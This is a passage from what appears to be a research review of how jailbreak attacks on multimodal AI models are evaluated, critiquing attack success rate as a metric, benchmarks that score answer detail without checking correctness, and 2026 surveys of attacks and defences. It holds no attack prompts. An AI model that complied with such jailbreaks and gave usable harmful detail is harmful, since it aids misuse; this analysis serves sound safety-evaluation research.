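where αₖ is the success rate for request k. Suppose attack A succeeds half the time on every request, and attack B always succeeds on half the requests and never on the rest. Both have an ASR of 50%, but β is 0 for A and 0.5 for B. After five independent tries, A would succeed at least once on 97% of the requests, while B would still be at 50%. A defence that turned B into A would leave the ASR unchanged and make the model much less safe against a persistent attacker.

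### Whether a harmful answer would help anyone

The detail score in OmniSafeBench-MM measures how explicit and self-contained an answer is, not whether it is correct. A model could invent a complete procedure that doesn't work, and the attack would still count as a full success. MMJailBench has the same limitation because it gives its top grade to detailed operational guidance without testing whether the guidance works.

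The value of a correct answer also depends on what the user could already find. A list of common fraud techniques may add little to an internet search, while help with fixing a particular mistake could matter a lot. To measure this, researchers would have to compare people who have the model's answer with people who have only ordinary sources, or at least ask specialists to check the answers. Neither benchmark's scoring includes such a comparison or check.

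Measuring the accuracy of the answers that get through could change how defences rank. On the same set of attacks, a defence that lets through one accurate answer has a lower attack success rate (ASR) than one that lets through ten vague or wrong answers, even though the accurate answer may be more harmful. This matters more for newer models, which are likely to get more of the details right when they comply.

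### What the surveys classify

The 2026 surveys organise the literature but don't fill these gaps. Li, Zhao and colleagues sort threats by whether they arise within one kind of input, in the mapping between kinds, or when the model combines them. They group defences into safety fine-tuning, preference training and methods that need no training. A table shows whether each defence covers different kinds of input, handles their combination and acts inside the model, but not how well it works.

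The survey's categories can also mislead. It lists SPA-VL and AdPO under human feedback, but GPT-4V chose the preferred answers for SPA-VL, and AdPO's preferred answers are the model's own descriptions of clean images.

Chen, Li and colleagues classify attacks, defences and metrics for text and image models. They repeat an argument that jailbreaks are inevitable because training data is never complete, language is ambiguous and generation is uncertain. Even if this is right, it implies only that some attacks will always succeed, not how many will or which defences reduce the number most.

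Xu, Hu and colleagues counted what earlier work measures, but only for text-only models. They report that 20 of 28 benchmarks, frameworks and surveys judge attacks by success rate alone, although the marks in their comparison table appear to add up to 18. In the same table, 14 works assess how well defences stop attacks. Five of these also measure whether the defended model stays useful, and only three of those five measure runtime overhead as well.
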